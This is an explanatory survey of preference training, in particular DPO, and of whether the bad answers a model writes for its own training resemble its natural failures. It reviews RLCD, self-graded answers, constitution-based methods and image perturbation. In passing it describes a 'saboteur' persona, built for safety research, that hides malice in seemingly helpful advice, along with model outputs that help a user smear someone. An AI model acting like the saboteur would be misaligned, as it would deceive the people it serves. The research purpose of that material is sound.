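# Whether the bad answers a model writes for its own training resemble its real failures

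## Preference pairs, rejected answers and what it means to resemble a real failure

Preference optimization is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text in bulk and then to imitate good answers to requests. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer that training should favour and a rejected answer that it should avoid. Developers use these pairs to make models more helpful, stop them from assisting with dangerous requests and reduce invented facts.

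Some methods save human labour by telling a model to answer badly, break a rule or insert an error, and then using the result as the rejected answer in training. Such an answer is a written negative. A natural failure is a bad answer that the model gives under the ordinary prompt, without being asked for one. Developers want fewer natural failures, but these methods train the model against written negatives instead. Researchers disagree about whether the two need to resemble each other.

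### How a preference pair changes a model

The older route from pairs to a better model goes through a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good demonstrations. They then have it answer each prompt twice, ask people which answer is better, and train the reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ to give the preferred answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model links numbers to choices: a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In the last phase, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

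$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before this phase. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could end up giving answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little.

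Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate scorer. For any reward $r$, the objective above has a known solution: multiply $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around. A language model implies a reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

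plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

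$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y^+$ the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over pairs. The loss is low when the model has moved towards the chosen answer, relative to where it started, by more than it has moved towards the rejected one. Its gradient shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

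Training steps against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The $\sigma$ in front is a weight, which is large when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's. Once the gap reaches 3, the weight is under 5%. (Reward accuracy, a common progress measure, is the share of training pairs that the implied rewards rank correctly.) The weight does not discount rejected answers that the model would never have given. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of exactly one half, however improbable its rejected answer is.

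The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling more. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including some that appear nowhere in the data. These could include a natural failure that no rejected answer resembles.

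The formula also conditions both answers on $x$, the ordinary prompt. If a model wrote the rejected answer under an instruction to fail, developers leave that instruction out of the training pair, so DPO lowers the probability of that answer as a reply to the ordinary prompt.

### Where rejected answers come from

In the original procedure, the model answers twice and a person picks the better answer. According to the textbook, a serious effort to collect these choices costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions, and a contract of about $500,000 is a small one. A reward model or an AI judge can pick instead. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small chat model built at the Chinese video platform Bilibili and trained on preference pairs from several sources. For writing tasks, the developers sampled the model's answers and ranked them with a reward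 model. For instruction following, people built the pairs by hand. For safety, the developers used the model's own replies to unsafe requests as the rejected answers. A sampled negative is a natural failure that developers collect from the model and use as a rejected answer.

The rejected answer can also come from a different model. For the open model Olmo 3, the developers took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For other pairs, a GPT judge compared answers from several models, always including weak ones, and the worst answer became the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind and another 10,000 from longer conversations. The mistakes in these rejected answers are unintended, but they are not the trained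 model's own.

Written negatives are rejected answers that a model was prompted to make bad. In *RLCD* (2023), by Yang, Klein and colleagues, the model answers one version of the prompt that encourages, for example, harmlessness and another that encourages harm, and the second answer is automatically the rejected one. The model that writes the bad answers can also be the one trained on them. For *From Proof to Program* (2025), researchers told GPT-4.1 to rewrite passages of good solutions to make them worse, then trained GPT-4.1 against the rewrites.

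Instructing a model to write bad answers is attractive partly because nobody has to label anything, since the instruction settles which answer is worse. It can also supply failures that are rare in ordinary sampling. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, finding one example takes about 10,000 samples and a reliable way to spot it, whereas an instruction can produce one on every prompt. Even ordinary errors can run short. *SeaPO* (2025), a method that injects chosen types of error, starts from the premise that the usual rejected answers contain too few errors.

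A few methods change the input without asking the model for a bad answer. The textbook describes making a rejected answer by dropping a constraint from the prompt. In its example, the model writes a poem about a goldfish without being told that each sentence must begin with "g", and the pair then goes into training with that request restored. The poem may be good in itself and bad only as an answer to the longer prompt.

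### On-policy and off-policy

Researchers usually describe the distance between training data and a model's own behaviour with the reinforcement learning terms "on-policy" and "off-policy", which they define either by where the data came from or by how likely a model is to produce them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls data on-policy if the model in training, or a recent checkpoint of it, generated them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *P²-DPO* method is for models that take images, call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability under the original image and prompt.

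The two definitions agree for sampled negatives, but they can disagree for written ones, and it is easy to confuse them. Zhang and colleagues produce rejected answers by showing the model noisy or partly erased images, and call the data on-policy "by definition" because the model wrote the answers. But an answer the model gives for a noisy image may be very unlikely for the clean one. The model's authorship doesn't prevent this, though they also filter the pairs by fluency and relative probability, which gives some protection.

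An answer is on-policy, in the sense that bears on resemblance, if the model in training is likely to produce it under the ordinary prompt, and off-policy if not. A written negative can be off-policy even when the same model wrote it, but it isn't always. Li and colleagues found that refusals written by people had high perplexity for their model, meaning that the model gave their wording low probability, and that training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Refusals that the model wrote itself, under a special system prompt, avoided both problems. Those refusals were chosen answers, not rejected ones, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that text a model writes on instruction can stay fairly close to what it would ordinarily write.

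### The question, stated exactly

Let $\pi$ be the model before preference training, $x$ an ordinary prompt, and $n$ an instruction to fail. Let $B(x)$ be the set of answers that are bad for $x$. A written negative is a draw

$$y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,n),$$

and a natural failure is a draw from $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ on condition that the answer is bad, so that each $y$ in $B(x)$ has probability

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(B(x)\mid x)},$$

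where the denominator is the model's total chance of failing on $x$. If a different model writes the negatives, its distribution replaces $\pi$ in the first expression only. The question is how far the two distributions differ over the prompts that matter, and whether the difference changes what training achieves.

A model's deliberately bad answers can differ from its natural failures because instructing it to answer badly is not the same operation as selecting the bad answers it gives anyway. Selection discards the good answers and leaves the proportions among the bad ones unchanged. If a model makes one mistake ten times as often as another, the same ratio holds among its natural failures. An instruction adds text to the input, and the model then computes a new probability for every next word. Nothing in a model's training forces the resulting distribution to match the selected one, and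 small shifts compound. If an instruction makes each of fifty words twice as likely, it makes the whole answer about $10^{15}$ times as likely.

There are also reasons to expect instructed failures to differ systematically from natural ones. Many natural failures happen where the model has no good answer available, or where a wrong continuation is more probable than the right one. A model told to fail can start from a correct answer and spoil it, so its errors may appear where they are easy to insert, or follow what people write about typical mistakes. The instruction also produces bad answers on prompts where $\pi(B(x)\mid x)$ is practically zero and there is no natural failure to resemble. Some designs try to narrow the gap. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the model attempts the problem, then writes the negative instruction in light of that attempt. Yang and colleagues accept that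 their two prompts "induce two different distributions" and want those distributions to differ as much as possible in the target quality and as little as possible in everything else.

### Four senses of resemblance

Suppose a model that rescales recipes gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong. It leaves one ingredient at the old quantity in 70 cases, converts cups to grams wrongly in 25, and drops a step in 5.

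Written negatives can resemble these failures by containing the same kinds of error. Coverage is the share of natural failures whose kind of error also appears among the written negatives. If the written negatives include unscaled ingredients and dropped steps but never a wrong conversion, coverage is 75%, and training has no examples of conversion errors.

Written negatives can also match real failures in frequency. A model's failure profile is how often it fails in each way on a given set of prompts, in this case 7%, 2.5% and 0.5%. A set of written negatives split evenly among the three errors covers them all but in the wrong proportions, with far too many dropped steps, the rarest error. A developer might want the extra examples if a dropped step is the error that could poison someone.

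A stricter standard requires the written negatives to have the same errors as the real failures on the same prompts. A model might forget to rescale an ingredient only when the list is long. Written negatives could match the 70, 25 and 5 and still put that error in a three-line pancake recipe, which the model always gets right. Whether an answer is wrong also depends on the prompt. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) calls answers "boundary failures" if they are wrong for the prompt at hand but right for a related one, such as a recipe for eight when the prompt asks for four.

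Last, a written negative can differ from a natural failure in surface form. The natural failure is a tidy, confident recipe with one wrong number. The written negative might call for forty cups of salt, or add a note that the amount is incorrect. A surface feature that gives away a written negative is a tell, and a model can learn to avoid the tell while still making the error. Preference training does affect style. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) always took the chosen answer from one model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. The chosen answers had more emojis, among other differences in style, and these differences appeared in the trained model's own output. Neither model was told to fail, so the experiment is evidence about what models learn from preference pairs, not about how written negatives look.

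If the bad answers a model writes contain each error at the same rate as its real failures on every prompt, they also match those failures in how often each error occurs overall, and therefore in which kinds of error occur. They may still differ in surface form.

Rejected answers that are closer to a model's own failures may not train it better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained several models once on pairs from their own samples and once on an existing dataset. On a chat benchmark, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own samples and 3.1 from the existing pairs, while Zephyr, another chat model, gained 5.6 from its own samples and 12.7 from the existing pairs. Both the preferred and the rejected answers changed, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the rejected ones. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)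 changed only the rejected answer. On programming tasks, with students of 7 to 72 billion parameters, incorrect answers from smaller models worked better than the student's own incorrect answers in all 18 combinations tested. These were still real failed attempts by some model, so the study did not test answers written to be wrong on purpose.

There are three views on written negatives. The first, which goes back to Yang and colleagues, is that a clear contrast between the two answers matters more than a realistic failure, because the contrast makes the label reliable. The second is that only the model's own failures change its behaviour. Supporters of this view can point to results like those of *CroCo* (2026), where the same training pipeline produced much smaller gains when another model supplied the answers. The third is that realistic failures can be written on purpose, for instance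 from a list of known errors, as in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025).

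## How a model is made to write its own bad answers

The main techniques for getting a model to write bad answers for training appeared in 2023 and 2024, and later methods mostly reuse them. Developers can change the prompt so that the model answers badly, have a model make a finished answer worse, or keep the model's answer to a damaged input, such as a photograph with added noise. The technique affects how closely the bad answers resemble the model's real failures, because it determines where the errors come from and how much of the rest of the answer is the model's own.

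### Two prompts that differ by a word

RLCD, the 2023 method of Yang and colleagues, starts with a base model, either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. A base model has only learned to continue text, so the researchers give it a transcript of a conversation rather than instructions. They add a short description in parentheses to the label that opens the assistant's next turn. To get a helpful answer they write "(giving a helpful response)", and to get a bad one they write "(giving an unhelpful response)". The model then continues both transcripts.

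For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random for each conversation. One pair is "(simulating a very kind person)" and "(simulating a really evil person)". For story outlines, they put the cue in the first words of the answer. An answer that begins "Here is a very generic outline" tends to turn out dull, and another opening introduces an outline "on a slightly different topic".

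An answer is labelled as rejected solely because of the prompt that produced it, and nobody checks the pair. The researchers generate pairs from about 40,000 starting prompts for each task, train a reward model on them, and then use reinforcement learning to improve LLaMA-7B against that reward model. The model being improved is always LLaMA-7B, so when LLaMA-30B writes the pairs, the bad answers come from a larger model in the same family.

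Yang and colleagues want the two prompts to push answers in opposite directions on the target quality but otherwise look as similar as possible. They found the similarity more worth working on because the model responded to even small hints about quality. Any other difference between the prompts can carry over into the answers, and the reward model may then learn to score it. For example, when the descriptions in the prompts mentioned politeness, the trained model soon learned to open with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward. The researchers therefore removed many of those mentions.

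The assistant's earlier turns were also relabelled with the opposite description, so in the transcript meant to produce an unhelpful answer, the earlier turns are labelled as helpful. This was meant to increase contrast, but it probably also makes the bad answer less like a natural failure. A model that fails in the middle of a conversation usually continues in the same manner as before, whereas these labels imply a sudden change of character.

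In one of the researchers' examples, a user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make a damaging claim about a person. Under the ordinary prompt, LLaMA-7B gave two answers with practical advice, one suggesting a tweet and the other a more general wording of the accusation. Under the discouraging prompt, it urged the user on "even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim". All three answers are harmful, but only under the discouraging prompt did the model call the accusation baseless. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, so it isn't evidence of how often that difference occurs.

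### Asking for an answer worth three out of ten

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, wanted to improve small models without an outside judge. Asking a small model to grade its own answers did not work well. Mistral-7B gave about 80% of them the same mark, 4 out of 5, which left little to learn from. So they had the model write answers to a specified grade instead. For the chosen answer, they added a line before the user's request that asked for "a top-notch response that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10". For the rejected answer, they asked for "a good response that merits a perfect score of" 3 out of 10. This wording is odd because it keeps "good" and "perfect", so only the number indicates that the answer should be worse. It also doesn't name a fault, so the model has to decide what makes an answer a 3.

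The procedure runs for three rounds. The model trained in one round writes the pairs for the next, so the bad answers always come from the current model. An earlier method with contrasting prompts built its dataset only once. The requested score for the rejected answer rises from 3 to 5 to 7 in the experiments, although the description of the method gives 9 for the last round. The rationale is that a wide gap in quality helps early on, but a model that can already distinguish a 3 from a 10 learns more from a closer pair. With the score fixed at 3, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, went from 23.4% after the first round to 23.7% after the third. With rising scores, it reached 25.9%. This gain is modest, and scores on the other benchmark barely differed.

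The training loss is a variant of DPO that adjusts each answer's reward for its length and requires the good answer's reward to exceed the bad answer's by a minimum margin.

The model sometimes mentions the requested grade in its answer. When the researchers used the high-score line at test time, some answers began with phrases such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer". The researchers use text-matching rules to delete answers like this when they build the pairs. These rules would miss an answer that is exaggeratedly bad but doesn't mention the score.

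Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works, and it bears directly on resemblance. Let $f(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r$ be the requested score. They assume that an answer is most likely to earn a score close to its true quality, with the probability falling off like a bell curve on either side. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi(y\mid x,r)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,(f(x,y)-r)^2\big)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

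where $\gamma$ sets how narrow the curve is. On this account, asking for a 3 takes the model's ordinary distribution and gives extra weight to answers whose quality is near 3.

If that were exactly right, written negatives would have the same mix of errors as natural failures of the same quality. The exponential factor depends only on an answer's quality, so it doesn't change how likely two equally bad answers are relative to each other. Suppose a model gets a date wrong ten times as often as it invents a quotation, and both mistakes deserve a 3. When instructed to write an answer that deserves a 3, it would still get dates wrong ten times as often as it invented quotations, just as if the 3s had been selected from its ordinary answers.

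But the formula describes an ideal reasoner that knows its own distribution, and a language model asked for a "3 out of 10" answer may not behave like one. Xu and colleagues checked the output with a separate reward model and found that higher requested scores produced better answers on average. This supports the ordering that their labels depend on, but it doesn't test whether the mix of errors matches the model's usual one, because a model could produce the same ordering with mistakes it never makes otherwise.

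### Spoiling a finished answer

The model can also start from a good answer and damage it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this approach Constitutional DPO and used it in *Weaver* to train a family of models for creative and professional writing. They first collected more than 200 principles from writers, editors and other content creators. One principle for fiction is that "The perspective should remain consistent with the outline or previous content." For each principle, the experts supplied one case that follows it and one that breaks it, and explained why.

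Wang and colleagues took the chosen answers from the top-rated examples in their training data, which they built largely from popular or hand-picked human writing. For each one, they gave GPT the principles for that kind of task, and it picked the one that best explained why the text was good. GPT then rewrote the text to violate that principle, "adding minimal modifications" and leaving the other strengths alone. The rewrite became the rejected answer. The team made 25,000 such pairs and trained on them with standard DPO.

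A small edit changes what DPO learns from a pair. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words (strictly, its tokens):

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before word $t$. If two answers are identical up to the edit, the terms for that shared opening are equal, and they cancel when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. The training signal therefore begins at the first changed word. Later words may match again, but they now follow different text, so their terms no longer cancel exactly. Two answers that a model writes separately, as in RLCD, may diverge from the first word, and then every difference between them contributes to the update, including differences that have nothing to do with quality.

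These errors are precise, but they have little to do with what the trained model gets wrong. GPT chooses each one by looking at what a good text does well. If a story keeps a steady point of view, GPT makes it shift, whether or not Weaver has ever had trouble with point of view. Weaver didn't write the words before the error either, so DPO teaches it to avoid a mistake in the middle of a passage it might never have written. Weaver's own mistakes could follow from weaker sentences earlier in the text.

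Wang and colleagues compared the finished models with other chatbots, and professional writers judged the largest model favorably. That comparison doesn't show how much the rewritten answers contributed.

Later work such as *From Proof to Program* keeps the rewriting step but has the model in training add the errors to the solutions. This removes the mismatch between two models, though each error still appears in an otherwise good solution.

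### Principles and their opposites

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, had a model write the rules for bad answers as well. In the first step of their method, SAMI, the researchers give a language model such as Claude Opus the names of two principles, ask it to define each, and then ask for "two antitheses that I can use as a contrastive prompt". For helpfulness, the antithesis (after some shortening by hand) was "Address human requests with vague and ambiguous responses." For harmlessness, it included "Disregard ethical and legal integrity."

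Combining the principles and their opposites gives four short constitutions: helpful and harmless, helpful but not harmless, harmless but not helpful, and neither. The model in training, Mistral-7B in the first experiment, receives a question and one of these constitutions, and follows that constitution in its answer. An answer can therefore be bad in one respect and good in the other.

These answers could easily serve as preference pairs, but Fränken and colleagues use them differently. They keep the constitution in the prompt during training and teach the model to match answers to constitutions. Suppose the model wrote $y_1$ under constitution $c_1$ and $y_2$ under $c_2$. Apart from constants, training raises

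$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x,c_1)}{\pi(y_1\mid x,c_1)+\pi(y_2\mid x,c_1)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x,c_1)}{\pi(y_1\mid x,c_1)+\pi(y_1\mid x,c_2)},$$

together with the same expression with 1 and 2 swapped. The left-hand term makes $y_1$ more likely than $y_2$ under $c_1$. It equals $\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_1\mid x,c_1)-\log\pi(y_2\mid x,c_1)\big)$, which has the form of the DPO comparison without the reference model. The right-hand term makes $y_1$ more likely under its own constitution than under the other one.

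SAMI differs from DPO in the swapped expression. If $c_2$ calls for vague answers and $y_2$ is vague, training makes $y_2$ *more* likely than $y_1$ under $c_2$, so no answer is always treated as the worse one. The model learns to follow whichever constitution it receives, and developers get good behaviour by supplying the good one when they use the model. In DPO, the frozen reference model helps to stop the model from drifting into gibberish. To prevent this in SAMI, the researchers take very few training steps (two, four and six in the three rounds for Mistral-7B).

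Resemblance to natural failures matters less for this objective, because SAMI doesn't train the model against its failures under the ordinary prompt. An antithesis doesn't have to describe a fault. In a later experiment on summaries, for example, Claude gave "standard, formal language" as the opposite of pirate jargon. A developer who wanted preference pairs from this material would have to label one response in each pair as worse and remove the constitutions, and the usual questions about written negatives would then apply.

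### Imagined objects and damaged pictures

Models that take images often describe things that aren't in them. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, deliberately provoked this failure. Their method, STIC, needs only unlabelled images. They had LLaVA-v1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, describe each of 6,000 photographs twice. For the chosen description, the model followed a long prompt that covered the subjects, setting, mood and colours.

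To produce the rejected description, the procedure chooses between two methods with equal probability. In one, the model receives one of eight prompts that invite invention, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene." In the other, it receives an ordinary prompt but a damaged photograph, with shifted colours or low resolution. The researchers then pair the rejected and preferred descriptions with a neutral request, such as "Explain what is depicted in the photograph." An imaginative description that suited its original prompt is therefore false as an answer to the neutral request.

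The prompts produce misleading descriptions. Deng and colleagues had the original model describe each image before answering a question about it, and measured accuracy on MMBench, a test of image understanding. The model scored 63.7 without a description, 50.7 with its ordinary descriptions, and 40.7 with descriptions from the inventive prompts.

The prompts can also leave signs that a bad answer was written on request. In a published example, the photograph shows a bottle of liqueur and some wine glasses on a table. The rejected description says that just out of frame "you might imagine" various things, including a waiter with a tray and a guest taking a photograph. A model that really hallucinates a waiter reports the waiter as a fact. One of the eight prompts ends with "Make the description affirmative", which looks like an attempt to prevent such hedging, but the other seven don't include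 this instruction.

The damaged photographs lead to different errors. One original shows a skier in a blue and yellow jacket, but the model reported a purple jacket when given a colour-shifted version. That answer fits the altered photograph and is wrong only for the original. Sometimes the answer is vague but mostly true. For a low-resolution picture of a child blowing out birthday candles, the model wrote that a person, "likely a child", was looking at a cake and that the background was blurred.

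STIC does little to follow RLCD's rule that the two prompts should look alike. Its step-by-step prompt encourages a structure that none of the other prompts mention, so the model may learn to prefer that structure as well as accuracy. Deng and colleagues only assume that the preferred answer in each pair is the better one "with high probability".

The training loss is the DPO loss plus $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. This reward is weak because $\alpha=1/1024$.

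To find out whether the rejected descriptions help, Deng and colleagues also trained a version on the chosen ones alone. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the original model scored 68.9, the version without rejected descriptions 71.8 and the full method 75.3. On a second benchmark, leaving them out eliminated the gain. The rejected descriptions therefore helped, but the test removed both kinds at once, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the invented objects or the damaged photographs.

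Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, get the bad answers only by altering images. Their method, SeVa, asks the model the same question about an original image and an altered one. The answer for the original becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one. If the two answers are identical, they discard the pair. In their main experiments, which used questions about images with text in them, this cut 16,000 pairs to about 8,000, so about half the time the alteration did not change the answer.

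Moderate damage to the image worked best. On MM-Vet, a broad test of image understanding, the original LLaVA-1.5 model scored 30.5. Training with flipped images raised the score to 33.7, with moderate noise to 37.2 and with heavy noise to 34.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most useful rejected answers are wrong but close to right. A difference in the number of training pairs may also have contributed, because a mild alteration leaves more identical answers to discard.

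SeVa's rejected answers are the model's real attempts to answer from an altered image. The model is never told to answer badly, so these aren't strictly written negatives, and they are unlikely to contain exaggerated errors or admissions that they are wrong. But nobody checks that they are wrong. If the model misreads the clear image and gets the altered one right, the pair trains it towards the mistake. Zhang and colleagues kept the idea in 2026 and added their filters.

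### When the instruction shapes the good answer

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wanted to give chatbots a stable personality, such as humorous, loving or poetic. For each personality, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous one. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and instructions to embody it, then writes the chosen answers. The student, for example Llama 3.1 8B, answers the same prompts "without any such instructions", and its answers become the rejected ones.

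The rejected answers are therefore ordinary samples from the model in training, and on-policy under either definition of the term. But they aren't necessarily failures. The original Llama declines in one sentence when asked where to buy steroids, while the version with a caring personality declines and suggests healthier approaches. The short refusal's only fault is that it lacks the desired character.

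The researchers made one of the eleven personalities, a saboteur that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice, for safety research. Here the teacher's harmful answers are labelled as chosen and the student's normal answers as rejected. DPO trains the student toward the chosen answers whether they are better or worse, because the label is its only information about quality.

Because the rejected answers are sampled from the student, training works on behaviour the student actually shows. But the two answers in each pair come from different models, GLM and Llama, so they may also differ in ways unrelated to the constitution, like the emojis in Huang and Goyal's experiment. RLCD avoids this by having one model write both answers. The training loss shares some features with STIC's. Maiya and colleagues use DPO with an added term that rewards the chosen answer directly, and they also penalize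 drift from the original model word by word.

### What each alteration guarantees

Later methods such as *SeaPO* and *Negative Self-Distillation* use the same basic techniques and also try to control which errors appear. This narrows the range of possible errors, but what a method can guarantee still depends largely on what its developers alter.

| What developers alter | Where | What this guarantees | What remains uncertain |
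|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Yang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Fränken and colleagues; about half the pairs of Deng and colleagues | The model wrote the two answers under different instructions. If it follows them, the answers differ in the intended way on average. | Whether a particular answer is bad, and whether the model would make the same errors under the ordinary prompt |
| The finished answer | Wang and colleagues | The rejected answer starts from a good one. If the rewriter obeys, the two differ in one known respect and share most of their text. | Whether the trained model ever makes that error, or would reach the passage in which it occurs |
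| The input | Zhu and colleagues; the other pairs of Deng and colleagues | The rejected answer is an attempt at the ordinary task with worse information. In SeVa it also differs from the chosen answer. | Whether the answer is wrong for the original image, and whether the model would give it there |
| Only the prompt for the chosen answer | Maiya and colleagues | The rejected answer is one that the trained model gave under the ordinary prompt. | Whether it has any fault beyond lacking the desired character |

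## The view that a clear contrast matters more than a realistic failure

One reason to prefer a clear contrast is that AI judges often pick wrongly when two answers are about equally good. If developers instead tell a model to write one answer badly, that answer may look unlike anything the model would ordinarily produce, but they can be more confident that it is the worse of the two.

### Why two ordinary answers can make a poor pair

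RLCD's main rival in 2023 was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which a language model picks the better of two ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues argue that the two answers are often so similar that the choice is mostly noise. In their example about ruining someone's reputation, both answers helped the user do harm, yet the labeller, LLaMA-7B, gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. That preference was stronger than the ones it gave for about 60% of pairs.

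A classifier usually learns a lot from examples near the boundary between good and bad. Yang and colleagues accept this but point out that it depends on correct labels. If nobody can label close pairs accurately, it may be better to leave them out.

They illustrate the argument with a simple statistical model. Each answer has a true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In RLAIF, both answers come from the same distribution, and the labeller perceives each one's quality with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. It then labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of pairs whose qualities differ by at most 0.2.

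RLCD instead labels each answer by the prompt that produced it. If the encouraging prompt raises average quality by 3 compared with the discouraging one, about 98% of labels are correct. Even among close pairs, 57.4% are correct, because the encouraged answer is slightly ahead more often than it is slightly behind. The drawback is that close pairs fall from about 11% of the data to about 1%.

Real labels were much worse than this. Yang and colleagues checked them with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When LLaMA-7B wrote the pairs, the reward model agreed with 68% of RLCD's helpfulness labels and 54% of its harmlessness labels, compared with 56% and 44% of RLAIF's. The reward model makes mistakes too, but 54% is close to chance. RLCD's labels were better than a weak AI judge's, but that doesn't show they were reliable.

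### What happened when the labeller improved

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with each method, then had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' answers to 1,000 prompts per task. They also tested a variant that kept RLCD's contrasting answers but had LLaMA choose the better one in each pair. This variant changes only the labels, so the answers are as unrealistic as before.

| Task | RLCD against RLAIF, 7B | RLCD against relabelled pairs, 7B | RLCD against RLAIF, 30B | RLCD against relabelled pairs, 30B |
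|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8 to 15.2 | 86.0 to 14.0 | 60.3 to 39.7 | 54.6 to 45.4 |
| Helpfulness | 85.4 to 14.6 | 86.3 to 13.7 | 47.8 to 52.2 | 47.3 to 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 78.5 to 21.5 | 88.8 to 11.2 | 35.9 to 64.1 | 36.4 to 63.6 |

The numbers are the percentages of comparisons each side won, with RLCD first. "7B" and "30B" are the sizes of the LLaMA model that wrote the pairs and, where needed, labelled them.

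With the 7B model, RLCD easily beat RLAIF, and it beat the relabelled pairs by about as much. This suggests that contrasting answers helped little once a weak labeller had marked them. The benefit came from knowing which prompt had produced which answer. With the 30B model, relabelling did about as well as RLCD on two tasks and clearly better on outlines.

Human raters favored RLCD more than GPT-4 did. They compared 200 pairs of answers per task and split nine points between the two answers in each pair. With 30B data, they gave RLCD's outlines 4.76 points on average and RLAIF's 4.24, while GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. But they too found a much smaller gap than with 7B data, where RLCD's outlines scored 5.97 and RLAIF's 3.03.

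Other comparisons help explain RLCD's early lead. When both RLAIF answers came from the encouraging prompt, RLCD still won 81.2 to 18.8 on harmlessness, so the wording of that prompt was not the cause. RLCD also beat a model trained only to imitate the good answers, by 69.7 to 30.3 on harmlessness according to GPT-4. Human raters saw practically no difference in harmlessness but clearly preferred RLCD on helpfulness. Because that model was also trained by a different method, the comparison can't isolate what the bad answers contributed.

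Other improvements to the labels also shrank RLCD's lead. When Yang and colleagues mixed 20% human-labelled data into both methods' 7B pairs, RLCD's lead on helpfulness fell to 55.8 against 44.2. Giving the 30B labeller worked examples of good judgements let RLAIF win on harmlessness, 57.9 to 42.1. The resulting RLAIF model was less helpful, however, and repeatedly gave vague replies about not being sure how to help.

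RLCD's advantage therefore depended on the labeller being unreliable. Today's AI judges are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so unreliable labels now justify written negatives mainly where judges still struggle, such as on errors they can't detect. Yang and colleagues had already suggested that developers with a strong labeller might deliberately make the two answers more alike, and that larger models might need prompts with a weaker contrast.

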